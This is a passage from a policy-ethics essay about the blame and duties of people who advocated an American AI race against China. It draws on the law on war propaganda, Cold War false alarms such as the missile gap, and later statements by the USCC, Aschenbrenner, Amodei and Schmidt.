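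Safety-minded donors paid for research that supported export controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded the think tanks CSET and RAND. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. A foundation can favour researchers who share its fears, and those researchers may hesitate to disappoint it, even though it doesn't profit from a chip ban. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer discloses this, and named the foundation among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

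Funding doesn't always decide what a think tank's staff write. The Revolving Door Project found that the Center for a New American Security had received more than $8 million from defence contractors since 2019, including at least $225,000 from Palantir. But Paul Scharre, who worked at the centre, warned in *Killer Apps*, a 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that the perception of a race would push countries to deploy unsafe AI. Critics of the arms race idea who dismissed everyone at the centre because of its donors would have missed an early argument for their own view.

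People who play down the race may also have money at stake. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. AI Now Institute points out that the controls closed off a huge market for Nvidia's chips, and that the company has encouraged other governments to build "sovereign AI", which would give it more customers. Anyone who distrusts Palantir's warnings because it sells software to the Pentagon has a similar reason to distrust Nvidia's reassurances, since it sells chips to China.

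### Snyder's account of exaggerated threats

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explained how interests like these can lead a whole country to exaggerate foreign threats. Before the First World War, German steelmakers and naval officers gained from building battleships, while landowners gained from tariffs on imported grain. Everyone else bore the costs, but each person lost too little to have much reason to organise. The groups traded support, so Germany got both policies, although the fleet alarmed Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia.

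The groups that profited from such policies tried to make them look necessary by spreading what Snyder called myths, such as that attackers had the advantage, that one small defeat would lead to many others, or that the country had to act before its chance disappeared. These groups were persuasive because they often had better information than the public. Snyder thought some leaders eventually believed their own propaganda. He expected democracies to do better, because voters who bear the costs can object if debate is open enough to reveal those costs.

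The AI industry fits part of this account. Contractors and AI companies would get most of the money from a race, while everyone would share the risk of a catastrophe. Snyder's idea of traded support may explain why the Trump administration could call for victory over China and still let Nvidia sell chips there, since both policies gave a powerful industry something it wanted. But this is only a guess, because officials also gave strategic reasons for the sales.

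Snyder's account can explain why people exaggerate a threat, but we need other evidence to show that they did. In the years before 1909, H. H. Mulliner, who had guns to sell as head of the British arms company Coventry Ordnance Works, kept warning his government that Germany was speeding up its naval building. Germany really was building a large fleet, so officials who ignored him because of his job would have missed a real rival. But it was building more slowly than the British government came to fear, and officials who believed everything he told them would have overestimated the threat.

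A financial interest should reduce the weight a listener gives to an advocate's claim. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing to AGI. If a disinterested expert would say China is racing 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, hearing the expert say so should raise the senator's estimate to 67%. If a contractor with software to sell would say it 95% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, hearing the contractor say so should raise the estimate only to 28%.

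These numbers are invented, but they show that a financial interest makes a speaker's word weaker evidence for a claim without making the claim less likely to be true. If the contractor hands the senator a Chinese budget document, the senator can check it without trusting the contractor.

### When a motive makes it worse

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing even if he only hopes for a reward, though his motive affects what we think of him. T. M. Scanlon made a related argument in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's reasons usually matter less to whether an act is permissible than to what it means for other people and how they should respond. So if warning about China was right, profiting from the warning didn't make it wrong, but a desire for profit could make someone more to blame for a careless warning, because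 he was willing to mislead people for money.

This charge would be most serious against Sam Altman, who reportedly told American officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while asking them for billions of dollars. If Altman knew he had no good evidence, he was trying to get public money by deception, which is much worse than repeating a rumour he believed. But the official who dismissed the story as a sales pitch was giving an opinion about Altman's purpose, which doesn't establish what Altman knew or believed. The public record therefore better supports asking him for his evidence than accusing him of lying.

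Sincere advocates can still be to blame if they let money influence what they believe, as Clifford's shipowner did. People who stand to gain from an alarming claim have more reason than others to look for evidence against it, because they may not notice how much they want it to be true.

No public evidence shows that Helberg told Reuters "China is racing towards AGI" for money. But he was advising a company that could gain from a race, so he should have been especially careful to check that claim before making it.

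## Can the ban on war propaganda set a standard for blame?

Under Article 20(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." The ban doesn't cover calls for an AI race. But judges have had to decide when a speaker is to blame for violence that other people commit, and some of their reasoning also applies to advocates who have broken no law.

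### What the law forbids

The ban dates from the start of the Cold War. In *Measures to be taken against propaganda*, adopted on 3 November 1947, the UN General Assembly condemned all propaganda "either designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to the peace or an act of aggression. The Soviet Union had wanted criminal penalties, but the Assembly only asked governments to promote friendly relations, within the limits of their constitutions. The United States, the Soviet Union and China (then under its Nationalist government) all voted for the resolution in the Assembly's First Committee.

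Australia's delegate, H. V. Evatt, also opposed propaganda that falsely attributed aggressive intentions, according to the United Nations (1947) record of the debate. Critics now make much the same charge against Americans who say that China is racing to dominate the world. But the final resolution didn't mention false accusations, so it would cover such an accusation only if it was designed or likely to endanger peace.

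The treaty took much longer, with delegates arguing about the ban from 1947 to 1961. Aswad (2023) retells the negotiations in *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards*, drawing on the work of Michael Kearney, the main historian of the ban. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted the ban, often citing what they called warmongering in the Western press. Western governments feared that it would become an excuse for censorship. Delegates turned down proposals to ban only "incitement" to war, then adopted the present wording by 53 votes to 21, with nine abstentions. They didn't define "propaganda" or "war".

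The United States voted against the ban. When it ratified the treaty in 1992, it added a reservation that Article 20 does not authorise or require any law restricting speech that the US Constitution protects. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. So the ban has almost no legal force in either country.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors the treaty. Its *General Comment 11* (1983) interprets the ban as covering propaganda "threatening or resulting in an act of aggression or breach of the peace". It exempts advocacy of self-defence that is in line with the UN Charter.

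Governments and lawyers then largely ignored the ban. Kearney's *The Prohibition of Propaganda for War in the International Covenant* called it "grossly neglected". Interest revived in 2022, when the European Union suspended the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik after the invasion of Ukraine. The EU's General Court upheld the suspension, partly on the basis of Article 20. The court held that the article covers repeated support for an ongoing illegal war, whereas Irene Khan, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, thought it covered only incitement before a war begins.

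Aswad proposes a stricter test. The ban would cover only intentionally spreading information that is likely to lead to imminent war, and "war" would mean an act of aggression. The argument rests on Article 19 of the same treaty, which allows a government to restrict speech only if the law is clear, has a legitimate aim, and does no more than necessary to achieve it. A ban on spreading ideas that might make war more acceptable one day would be too vague, and governments have milder ways to deal with distant dangers.

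This comes close to the American rule. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that there might be "revengeance" against the government. The justices held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Asking Congress to fund an AGI programme isn't a call for unlawful action, so this rule would protect the speaker even if Congress were about to vote.

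### How courts have judged speakers

The Nuremberg tribunal tried two Nazi propagandists in 1945 and 1946. One of them, Julius Streicher, edited *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic newspaper. According to *Assessing Guilt*, an account by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the judges found that 23 of its articles from 1938 to 1941 had called for the extermination of the Jews. Streicher said he had meant only "to inform" and "enlighten" his readers, and that he learned of the killings after his arrest. But he had subscribed to a Swiss Jewish newspaper that reported them. The prosecutors couldn't prove that his articles had caused any of the killings, but the judges convicted him of crimes against humanity because he had incited murder while it was going on. The Allies hanged him. The judges acquitted him of conspiring to wage aggressive war, since he had no real part in the policies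 that led to it.

Hans Fritzsche ran the Propaganda Ministry's radio division and made antisemitic statements on his own programme. The judges acquitted him because they weren't convinced that he meant to incite atrocities. They thought he wanted to build support for Hitler and the war. They also found that he had sometimes broadcast false news, but saw no proof that he knew it was false. For example, he had repeated the German navy's false claim that no German submarine was near the liner *Athenia* when it sank. The Soviet judge dissented, arguing that the regime had needed systematic lies as much as it needed weapons.

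A third case makes the law less clear. Gordon, in *The Forgotten Nuremberg Hate Speech Case* (2014), points out that an American court at Nuremberg later convicted Otto Dietrich, Hitler's press chief, of crimes against humanity, although his words did not directly call for violence. Gordon thinks courts should follow that judgment when speech dehumanises people and prepares others to commit atrocities against them. But he would still require the speech to serve a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and no call for an AI race does that.

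The most detailed ruling concerns the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The defendants were Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, who had helped found the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze, who edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda held that hate speech is not incitement to genocide unless it directly calls for genocide. They also held that an ambiguous phrase can be a direct call if listeners understand exactly what it means. The judges found that RTLM's broadcasts between January and 6 April 1994, the day the president died and the killing began, did not directly incite genocide, but that some later broadcasts did.

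The Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges also distinguished inciting a crime from causing one. Incitement to genocide is complete once the words are made public, even if nobody acts on them. The judges found that some of *Kangura*'s 1994 articles had incited genocide, although the evidence did not show that the newspaper had contributed significantly to the killings. Someone who promotes the idea of an arms race can likewise be to blame for a reckless statement that changed nothing.

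The judges had no evidence that Nahimana took an active part in RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April. They still held him responsible for the incitement in them because he could have stopped or punished the staff and did not. They cleared Barayagwiza of responsibility for the same broadcasts because the evidence did not prove he still controlled the staff. Someone who chairs a commission or edits a journal has a similar, though much less grave, responsibility for a careless claim they could have stopped.

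### Does the ban cover calls for an AI race?

None of the five best-known American calls for a race is a call to attack China. Funding research, building a chip factory or giving data centres a priority rating is not an act of aggression, even if it alarms a rival. Wang wrote of an "AI war", but he wanted federal investment.

The calls for an AI race are outside the ban because they don't urge aggression, so they don't need its exception for self-defence. Most of their authors say they want to defend the United States or its allies, but that would not protect a text that called for an illegal attack, because the exception covers only self-defence that the UN Charter allows. Russia also claimed to be defending itself when it invaded Ukraine.

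Some passages come closer to war propaganda than others. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would probably let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. But he was describing what a lead would make possible, and he warned about the temptation to strike first. Amodei wanted democracies to cut their adversaries off from advanced chips until they accepted a bargain. That is coercion, but refusing to sell chips is not armed force. The blockades included in the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression involve using armed forces to close another country's ports or coasts.

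*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to war propaganda when it proposes that states threaten to bomb a rival's data centres as a last resort. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so bombing a data centre to stop it would probably be illegal and could be an act of aggression.

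Even so, the ban would probably not cover *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang meant the threat of bombing to make bombing unnecessary, and nothing they wrote was likely to start a war soon. It would be different if someone went on television during a crisis and urged the president to bomb a particular Chinese data centre that night. The paper also argued against a race to superintelligence. The law on war propaganda is a poor guide to who promoted an AI race, because it is about violence, and people can promote a dangerous race without mentioning violence.

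### A six-factor test

The same treaty also bans incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. Experts who met in Morocco adopted guidance on that ban, the UN human rights office (OHCHR)'s *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012). Faith4Rights' *One-pager on “incitement to hatred”* (2022) explains that a statement should count as a crime only if it meets all six parts of the plan's test. The table adapts the test to a different harm, pushing governments into a dangerous race to AGI, and applies it to the USCC's first recommendation and to Aschenbrenner's essay.

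| Factor | USCC's AGI recommendation | *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Context: did the setting make harm more likely? | Partly. Relations were tense, but the two governments were talking about AI | Partly, for the same reason |
| Speaker: did the audience have reason to defer to them? | Yes. Congress created the commission to advise it | Partly. He had worked at OpenAI but held no office |
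| Intent: did they want the harm? | No. They wanted a race, but not a disaster | No. He also wanted to win safely |
| Content: was it direct and one-sided? | Yes. It called for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, without safety terms | Partly. He wrote that America "must win", but discussed the dangers at length |
| Reach: did it reach many people, or people who could act? | Yes. It went to Congress and made international news | Yes. Officials passed it around |
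| Likelihood: was harm reasonably probable? | Doubtful. Congress and the president would have had to act first | Doubtful. Officials would have had to adopt the idea first |

The commission's recommendation meets more of the conditions than the essay does, because of who wrote it and what it left out. But neither text would be a crime under this test, because nothing suggests that the authors wanted a catastrophe, and negligence or recklessness is not enough under the Rabat Plan. That is a sensible rule for criminal punishment, but carelessness can still deserve blame. If the test were whether the authors should have foreseen the danger, both texts would meet it, since researchers had already warned that racing could make AI less safe.

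The six factors do not include whether a statement is true. This makes sense for incitement to hatred, since accurate facts can't justify a call for violence against a minority. But it is a serious gap in a test for warnings about a rival. Suppose the commissioners had published the same recommendation with proof of a secret Chinese crash programme. It would have been just as direct and reached as many people, but they would have deserved much less blame.

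A moral version of the test therefore needs a seventh question, about how good the speaker's evidence was and whether they claimed more than it supported. The Nuremberg judges considered something similar when they asked whether Fritzsche knew his news was false. Helberg claimed more than the public evidence established when he said that "China is racing towards AGI."

### Objections to borrowing from the law

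People might keep honest warnings to themselves if they expected others to judge them by this standard. In the 1930s Winston Churchill repeatedly warned Britain about German rearmament. Some of his figures for the German air force were too high, but he was right about the danger. The General Assembly's phrase "likely to provoke" could have covered his speeches, since even an accurate warning can push two countries closer to war.

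The seventh question weakens this objection. People could still speak about China, as long as they showed their evidence and wrote "might" when they didn't know. Someone who had checked the available evidence carefully would also be excused for an honest mistake. Dropping the question and blaming people only for how alarming they sound would be unfair to those whose alarming claims are true.

Governments could also use such a standard selectively. The first Rwandan media judgment, in 2003, blurred the line between hate speech and incitement, and repressive governments then used it to justify imprisoning or harassing journalists in Chad, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al*. Russia reported in 2019 that it had a law against calls for aggressive war, and three years later it invaded Ukraine.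 Aswad found that the UN Human Rights Committee did not mention Russia's war propaganda when it reviewed the country in 2022, although the committee had repeatedly pressed European democracies to accept the ban in full.

Critics of Americans who promote an AI race can be selective too. If they apply these questions to Aschenbrenner, they should also apply them to Chinese officials who call AI a focus of international competition, and to people who assure the public that no race exists. A ban on war propaganda would not cover those assurances, even if they were false.

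The most misleading thing to borrow from this law is the comparison with war crimes. Streicher called for the murder of a people while others were murdering them, whereas Aschenbrenner and the commissioners wanted their country to build a technology first. The word "propaganda" is also loaded, because, as *International Legal Responses to “Propaganda for War”* (2024) notes, the public came to associate it with Goebbels after the Second World War. A critic can ask who was speaking, what they knew and what they left out without calling anyone a warmonger.

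## What do advocates owe when a claimed race proves doubtful?

Suppose an advocate had good reason to say in 2024 that China might be racing to AGI, but two more years of Chinese policy have made her doubt it. She did nothing wrong when she spoke, but some of her readers still believe her, and officials may be making plans based on what she wrote. In the 1940s and again in the 1950s, scientists and analysts in the United States supported crash programmes against rivals that turned out not to have them. Their responses when they found out help show what an advocate in this position owes.

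### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for six years. After German chemists split the uranium atom, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb. On 2 August 1939 his fellow refugee Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely Szilárd's work, warning President Roosevelt of the danger. In it, Einstein made modest requests for official contact with physicists, help paying for experiments, and a supply of uranium. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year.

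Germany's leaders decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Belfield (2022) explains in *Are you really in a race?* that they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Their chief nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The Americans didn't know about this decision and kept going. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter. He had joined the project only because he feared one, so he resigned. No other scientist left for this reason. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who later wrote a history of American nuclear planning, the authorities threatened to deport Rotblat if he told the others why he was leaving.

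Those who stayed could cite the war with Japan as a reason. Szilárd stayed too, and in July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, but the petition never reached him. Einstein, who did not work on the bomb, later called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the fear of a German bomb partly excused it.

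### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel of experts for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles. By the following summer, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1961, which might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

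Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, clearly believed in the gap. He worked 70-hour weeks, and he and a colleague turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

New intelligence in 1961 contradicted estimates of several hundred Soviet missiles. Ellsberg recalled that the Soviets turned out to have exactly four, while the United States had about 40. The declassified estimate from that September was 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", so the Americans had partly fallen for a bluff. Ellsberg also concluded that Khrushchev had not wanted to be able to disarm the United States, because otherwise he would have built far more missiles while he had the chance.

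American officials corrected the mistake badly. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the White House disowned the remark. In October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that America was well ahead, in a speech Ellsberg had helped shape. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Belfield thinks the speech humiliated him and may have helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Belfield also treats the largest nuclear test in history as a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced that test four days before Gilpatric spoke. The American buildup continued regardless, and by 1967 the country had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

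Ellsberg judged himself and his RAND colleagues harshly: "Unintentionally, yet inexcusably, we made our country and the world less safe." This may be too severe, since they were relying on the government's secret estimates. But Army and Navy analysts disputed those estimates at the time, so someone at RAND could have asked why.

### Belfield's warning

Belfield, who worked on catastrophic risks at Cambridge, wrote this history for people in AI. He worried that they would come to believe in an "AGI gap" and call for a crash programme, which at 0.4% of GDP would cost about $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely version was an American project motivated by fear of a Chinese one. The USCC proposed such a project two and a half years later.

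He advised readers to support a sprint only if they are highly confident that a rival is sprinting. As evidence, they could look for top researchers who stop publishing, large concentrations of computing power and unusual government spending. He also advised them to be wary of secrecy, which had allowed both myths to persist, and to remember that governments can't build such things without scientists, who are free to refuse.

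When the journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the commission's proposal in Obsolete in 2024, he too compared it to the missile gap. He pointed out that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told a Washington think tank the previous week that America faced a "compute gap". The commissioners reported that month that America was ahead in total computing power.

The most damaging objection to Belfield's essay is that he chose cases that suited his argument. One reader complained that he mentioned examples on the other side only briefly and drew no lessons from them. For instance, Americans thought the Soviets would need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four. Two false alarms out of three would be much more worrying than two out of 50. Belfield accepted that his essay couldn't show whether people overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them.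 He had meant it as a cautionary tale, to make people check whether they were in the same position as Szilárd or Ellsberg.

Another reader suspected that this criticism relied on hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb and ignoring one would have been terrible. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew, but replied that the buildup had not stopped when better information arrived. This reply is convincing, and it moves the blame from Einstein's letter to the continued buildup after 1942. Belfield's suggestion that the scientists brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade is less convincing, because Einstein's letter at first produced only a committee with $6,000 to spend, and a British report in 1941 did more to persuade Washington that a bomb was practical.

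### When the alarm was right

Britain's debate over the German air force in the 1930s shows how harmful a false reassurance can be. In November 1934, Churchill told the House of Commons that Germany would soon match Britain in the air. Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister the next year, replied that Britain would keep a comfortable lead. On 22 May 1935, Baldwin told the House that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong", as the government announced a faster expansion of the air force. He corrected himself in front of the people he had misinformed and then helped to repair the damage. But he had relied partly on Hitler's exaggerated claim to have caught up with Britain, which shows that a correction needs as much checking as the original statement.

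President Nixon announced in 1969 that America was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating. Partly for that reason, they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Americans had been right.

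The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had thought it plausible that tainted meat caused the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as the Soviet government claimed. When Russia opened up, he led a team there to find out whether he had been wrong. The team mapped where the victims had been and showed that those places were downwind of a military site. He published the result in *Science* in 1994.

### The *New York Times* and Iraq

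On 26 May 2004, 14 months after the invasion of Iraq, the editors of *The New York Times* published a note about their reporting on Iraqi weapons. They had found coverage that was "not as rigorous as it should have been". They named articles, explained what was wrong with them, and said the paper had relied too much on Iraqi exiles who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

One example was a front-page story from September 2002 about aluminium tubes that Iraq was supposedly buying to make nuclear material. Within days the reporters learned that American intelligence agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for, but the paper reported this deep in an article on page A13. The editors admitted that they had often given alarming claims more space than later stories that cast doubt on them.

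Their note is a good model because it was specific and voluntary. One flaw is that it ran on page A10, although some of the articles it corrected had been on the front page.

### Four duties

A doctor prescribes a drug that is safe according to all the research. Five years later, a study finds that it damages the heart. The doctor did nothing wrong by prescribing it, but she must still ring her patients, because they are taking the drug on her advice and may not hear about the study from anyone else. If she reads the study and doesn't ring them, she is to blame for any harm the drug does them from then on.

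The public relies on an advocate much as patients rely on a doctor. Someone who warns that a rival is racing invites other people to act on the warning without checking everything themselves, and they may go on doing so for years. An honest mistake can therefore create duties as easily as a careless one.

An advocate should keep checking new evidence for as long as people are likely to act on the claim. A blogger who once speculated about China could reasonably move on to other subjects, but someone who asked Congress for a crash programme should review the evidence regularly, especially before asking for anything else on the same grounds.

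**Advocates should correct the claim as prominently as they made it.** They should do so once they would no longer make it in the same words, even if nobody has disproved it. An advocate who said that China "is" racing and now thinks there is a 30% chance that it is should say so. If a million people read the claim and only 50,000 read the correction, at least 950,000 people who read the claim haven't seen it corrected. Advocates can't control what newspapers print, but they can offer the correction to the outlet that carried the claim.

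**Advocates should withdraw from the project that the claim justified.** Rotblat did this and suffered somewhat for it. People may stay if they have another reason that would have been good enough to make them join. Otherwise they are continuing because they have already started. They may also stay to make the project safer, as Szilárd tried to do, but only while they have some real influence over it.

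**Advocates owe help in undoing the damage.** How much they owe depends on how much they contributed to it and how careless they were. The doctor who followed the research owes her patients a phone call and perhaps a new prescription. If she had ignored an earlier warning about the drug, she would owe them much more. Rotblat did more than anyone could have demanded of him. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

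These duties would be easier to meet if critics didn't treat every correction as an admission of wrongdoing. An advocate who expects her opponents to quote the correction against her for years has a strong reason to keep quiet.

### What the commission has done since 2024

The USCC has not repeated its call for an AGI programme in its key recommendations since then, but it has not publicly withdrawn the call either. The table compares its last three annual reports.

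| Report | Recommendations | AGI programme | Other requests on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 32 | At the top of the list | Priority ratings for AI suppliers |
| November 2025 | 28 | Not among the nine public key recommendations, but a tenth is classified | Renting advanced chips to China through the cloud instead of selling them |
| November 2026 | 30 | Not mentioned in press coverage | Security checks on Chinese open models, conditions on chip exports |

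The commissioners' first recommendation in 2025 was a new agency for sanctions and export controls. Commissioner Leland Miller told reporters that government departments had been working separately and that the commission wanted these controls to be more than a bargaining chip in trade talks (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). All the commissioners voted for the report, as they had in 2024 (USCC, *2025 Report to Congress*, 2025).

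The commissioners did call for a crash effort in a different technology, asking Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. They wrote that the commission "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break codes (USCC's *Recommendations*), and added that China was probably hiding its most advanced work. "Presumes" is better than the "is" that Jacob Helberg had used about AGI, because it makes clear that the claim is an assumption. But the commissioners didn't say how likely they thought it was. And if they also assume that China is hiding its work, a lack of evidence can't count against the claim.

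The classified recommendation concerns competition with China in advanced technology. In *The China Commission's Report*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, host Jordan Schneider jokingly asked Michael Kuiken whether it was another Manhattan Project. Kuiken told him to look at the classified annex, as anyone with a security clearance would have to. He then brought up the AGI proposal himself, said that Helberg and another commissioner, Cliff Sims, had worked on it with him, and added, "We were way ahead of the curve on that conversation." Schneider replied that "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job without the government.

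Kuiken was still proud of the proposal a year later, with some reason, since far more people in Washington were talking about AGI by then. But raising the subject early doesn't show that he was right about China. Schneider's reply also raises another difficulty, because if private companies are building AGI anyway, the case for a government programme has to rest on something the companies can't do.

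By 2026 the commissioners were mostly talking about other things. In March, when the commission published Luong's paper on China's open models, Kuiken spoke of a "deployment gap" in robots and other machines that use AI (The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*). In June the chair, Randall Schriver, referred to "the competition with China over artificial intelligence" in USCC's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). In August Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. The 2026 annual report proposes independent security assessments before Americans use Chinese open models in areas such as critical infrastructure. It also proposes requiring exporters to certify that selling advanced AI chips to China won't leave American buyers short (Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026)).

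The commissioners have also done more to check their views. In July 2026 a delegation visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where it met Chinese officials, think tanks and businesses and discussed AI. Kuiken promised to try to return every year so that "our analysis keeps pace with a relationship that does not stand still" (ChinaTechNews.com's *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026)).

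Kuiken complained that the commission, on its first visit to China in seven years, had failed to get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, thought Beijing saw the commission as a participant in American policymaking rather than a neutral investigator, and so saw little to gain from letting technology executives speak to it frankly. Both remarks come from *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a report by the nationalist Chinese website 观察者网 that drew on Reuters and was openly hostile to the commission. If Simon is right, the commission's past advice has made it harder to find out whether that advice was sound.

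The commission still owes Congress a clear statement about its 2024 recommendation for an AGI programme. Its own analyst, Luong, has since described a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through industry, and the commissioners could easily say in an annual report whether this changes their minds. They might reasonably answer that they still want the programme, because their recommendation never depended on proof of a Chinese one. Some commissioners who voted in 2024 have left, but the commission gave the advice as a body, so its current members also have a duty to update it.

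Helberg himself told Reuters that China was racing to AGI, so he should either give his evidence or say publicly that he put it too strongly. Congress never created the programme, so neither he nor the commission has a project to withdraw from. A researcher who joined an AI company to beat China to AGI is closer to Rotblat's position and should ask herself whether she would still take the job today.

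### Schmidt, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Eric Schmidt has changed his emphasis more openly than the commission has. Five months after he argued against a Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and his colleague Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI. They warned that America might fall behind China because the Chinese cared much less about surpassing human intelligence and much more about using the AI they already had. Schmidt still wanted America to win, but in a contest to put AI to use. The NSCAI's 2021 report did not claim that China was racing to AGI, so he had no such claim to retract, but his essay helped correct the claim where others had made it.

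Leopold Aschenbrenner does not appear to have published a later assessment of China's aims. His fund's public filings list what he bought, but not whether he still expects an all-out Chinese effort. He owes less of a correction than Helberg because he said in 2024 that he did not know the party's intentions. But he did make a forecast, and many officials read it. China has had two and a half years to respond to progress in AI, and there is no public sign of the all-out effort he told Americans to plan for. He may think it is still coming, or that China has hidden it, and readers who took his advice would benefit from knowing which.

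In 2024 Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its rivals, but in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI also promised to go slower, and leading AI executives signed a safety agreement with President Trump on 29 September.

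The two positions partly overlap. Amodei still rejects a general pause, because of the same fear of authoritarian states that motivated the "entente". He also still opposes selling advanced chips to China, and blocking those sales would protect a lead while American companies slowed down. But he has given up, at least for now, the idea that the coalition should move as fast as it can. He presented the 2024 strategy as his best guess at the time, so he has no reason to be embarrassed about revising it.

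His fear of autocracies never depended on a particular Chinese programme, so he doesn't have to retract it if the evidence for one is weak. But his new advice depends on how far behind China is, because American companies would lose their lead if a slowdown delayed them by more than that gap. Someone who asks for a slower pace and says that China limits how slow it can be owes the public an estimate of the gap and the evidence for it.
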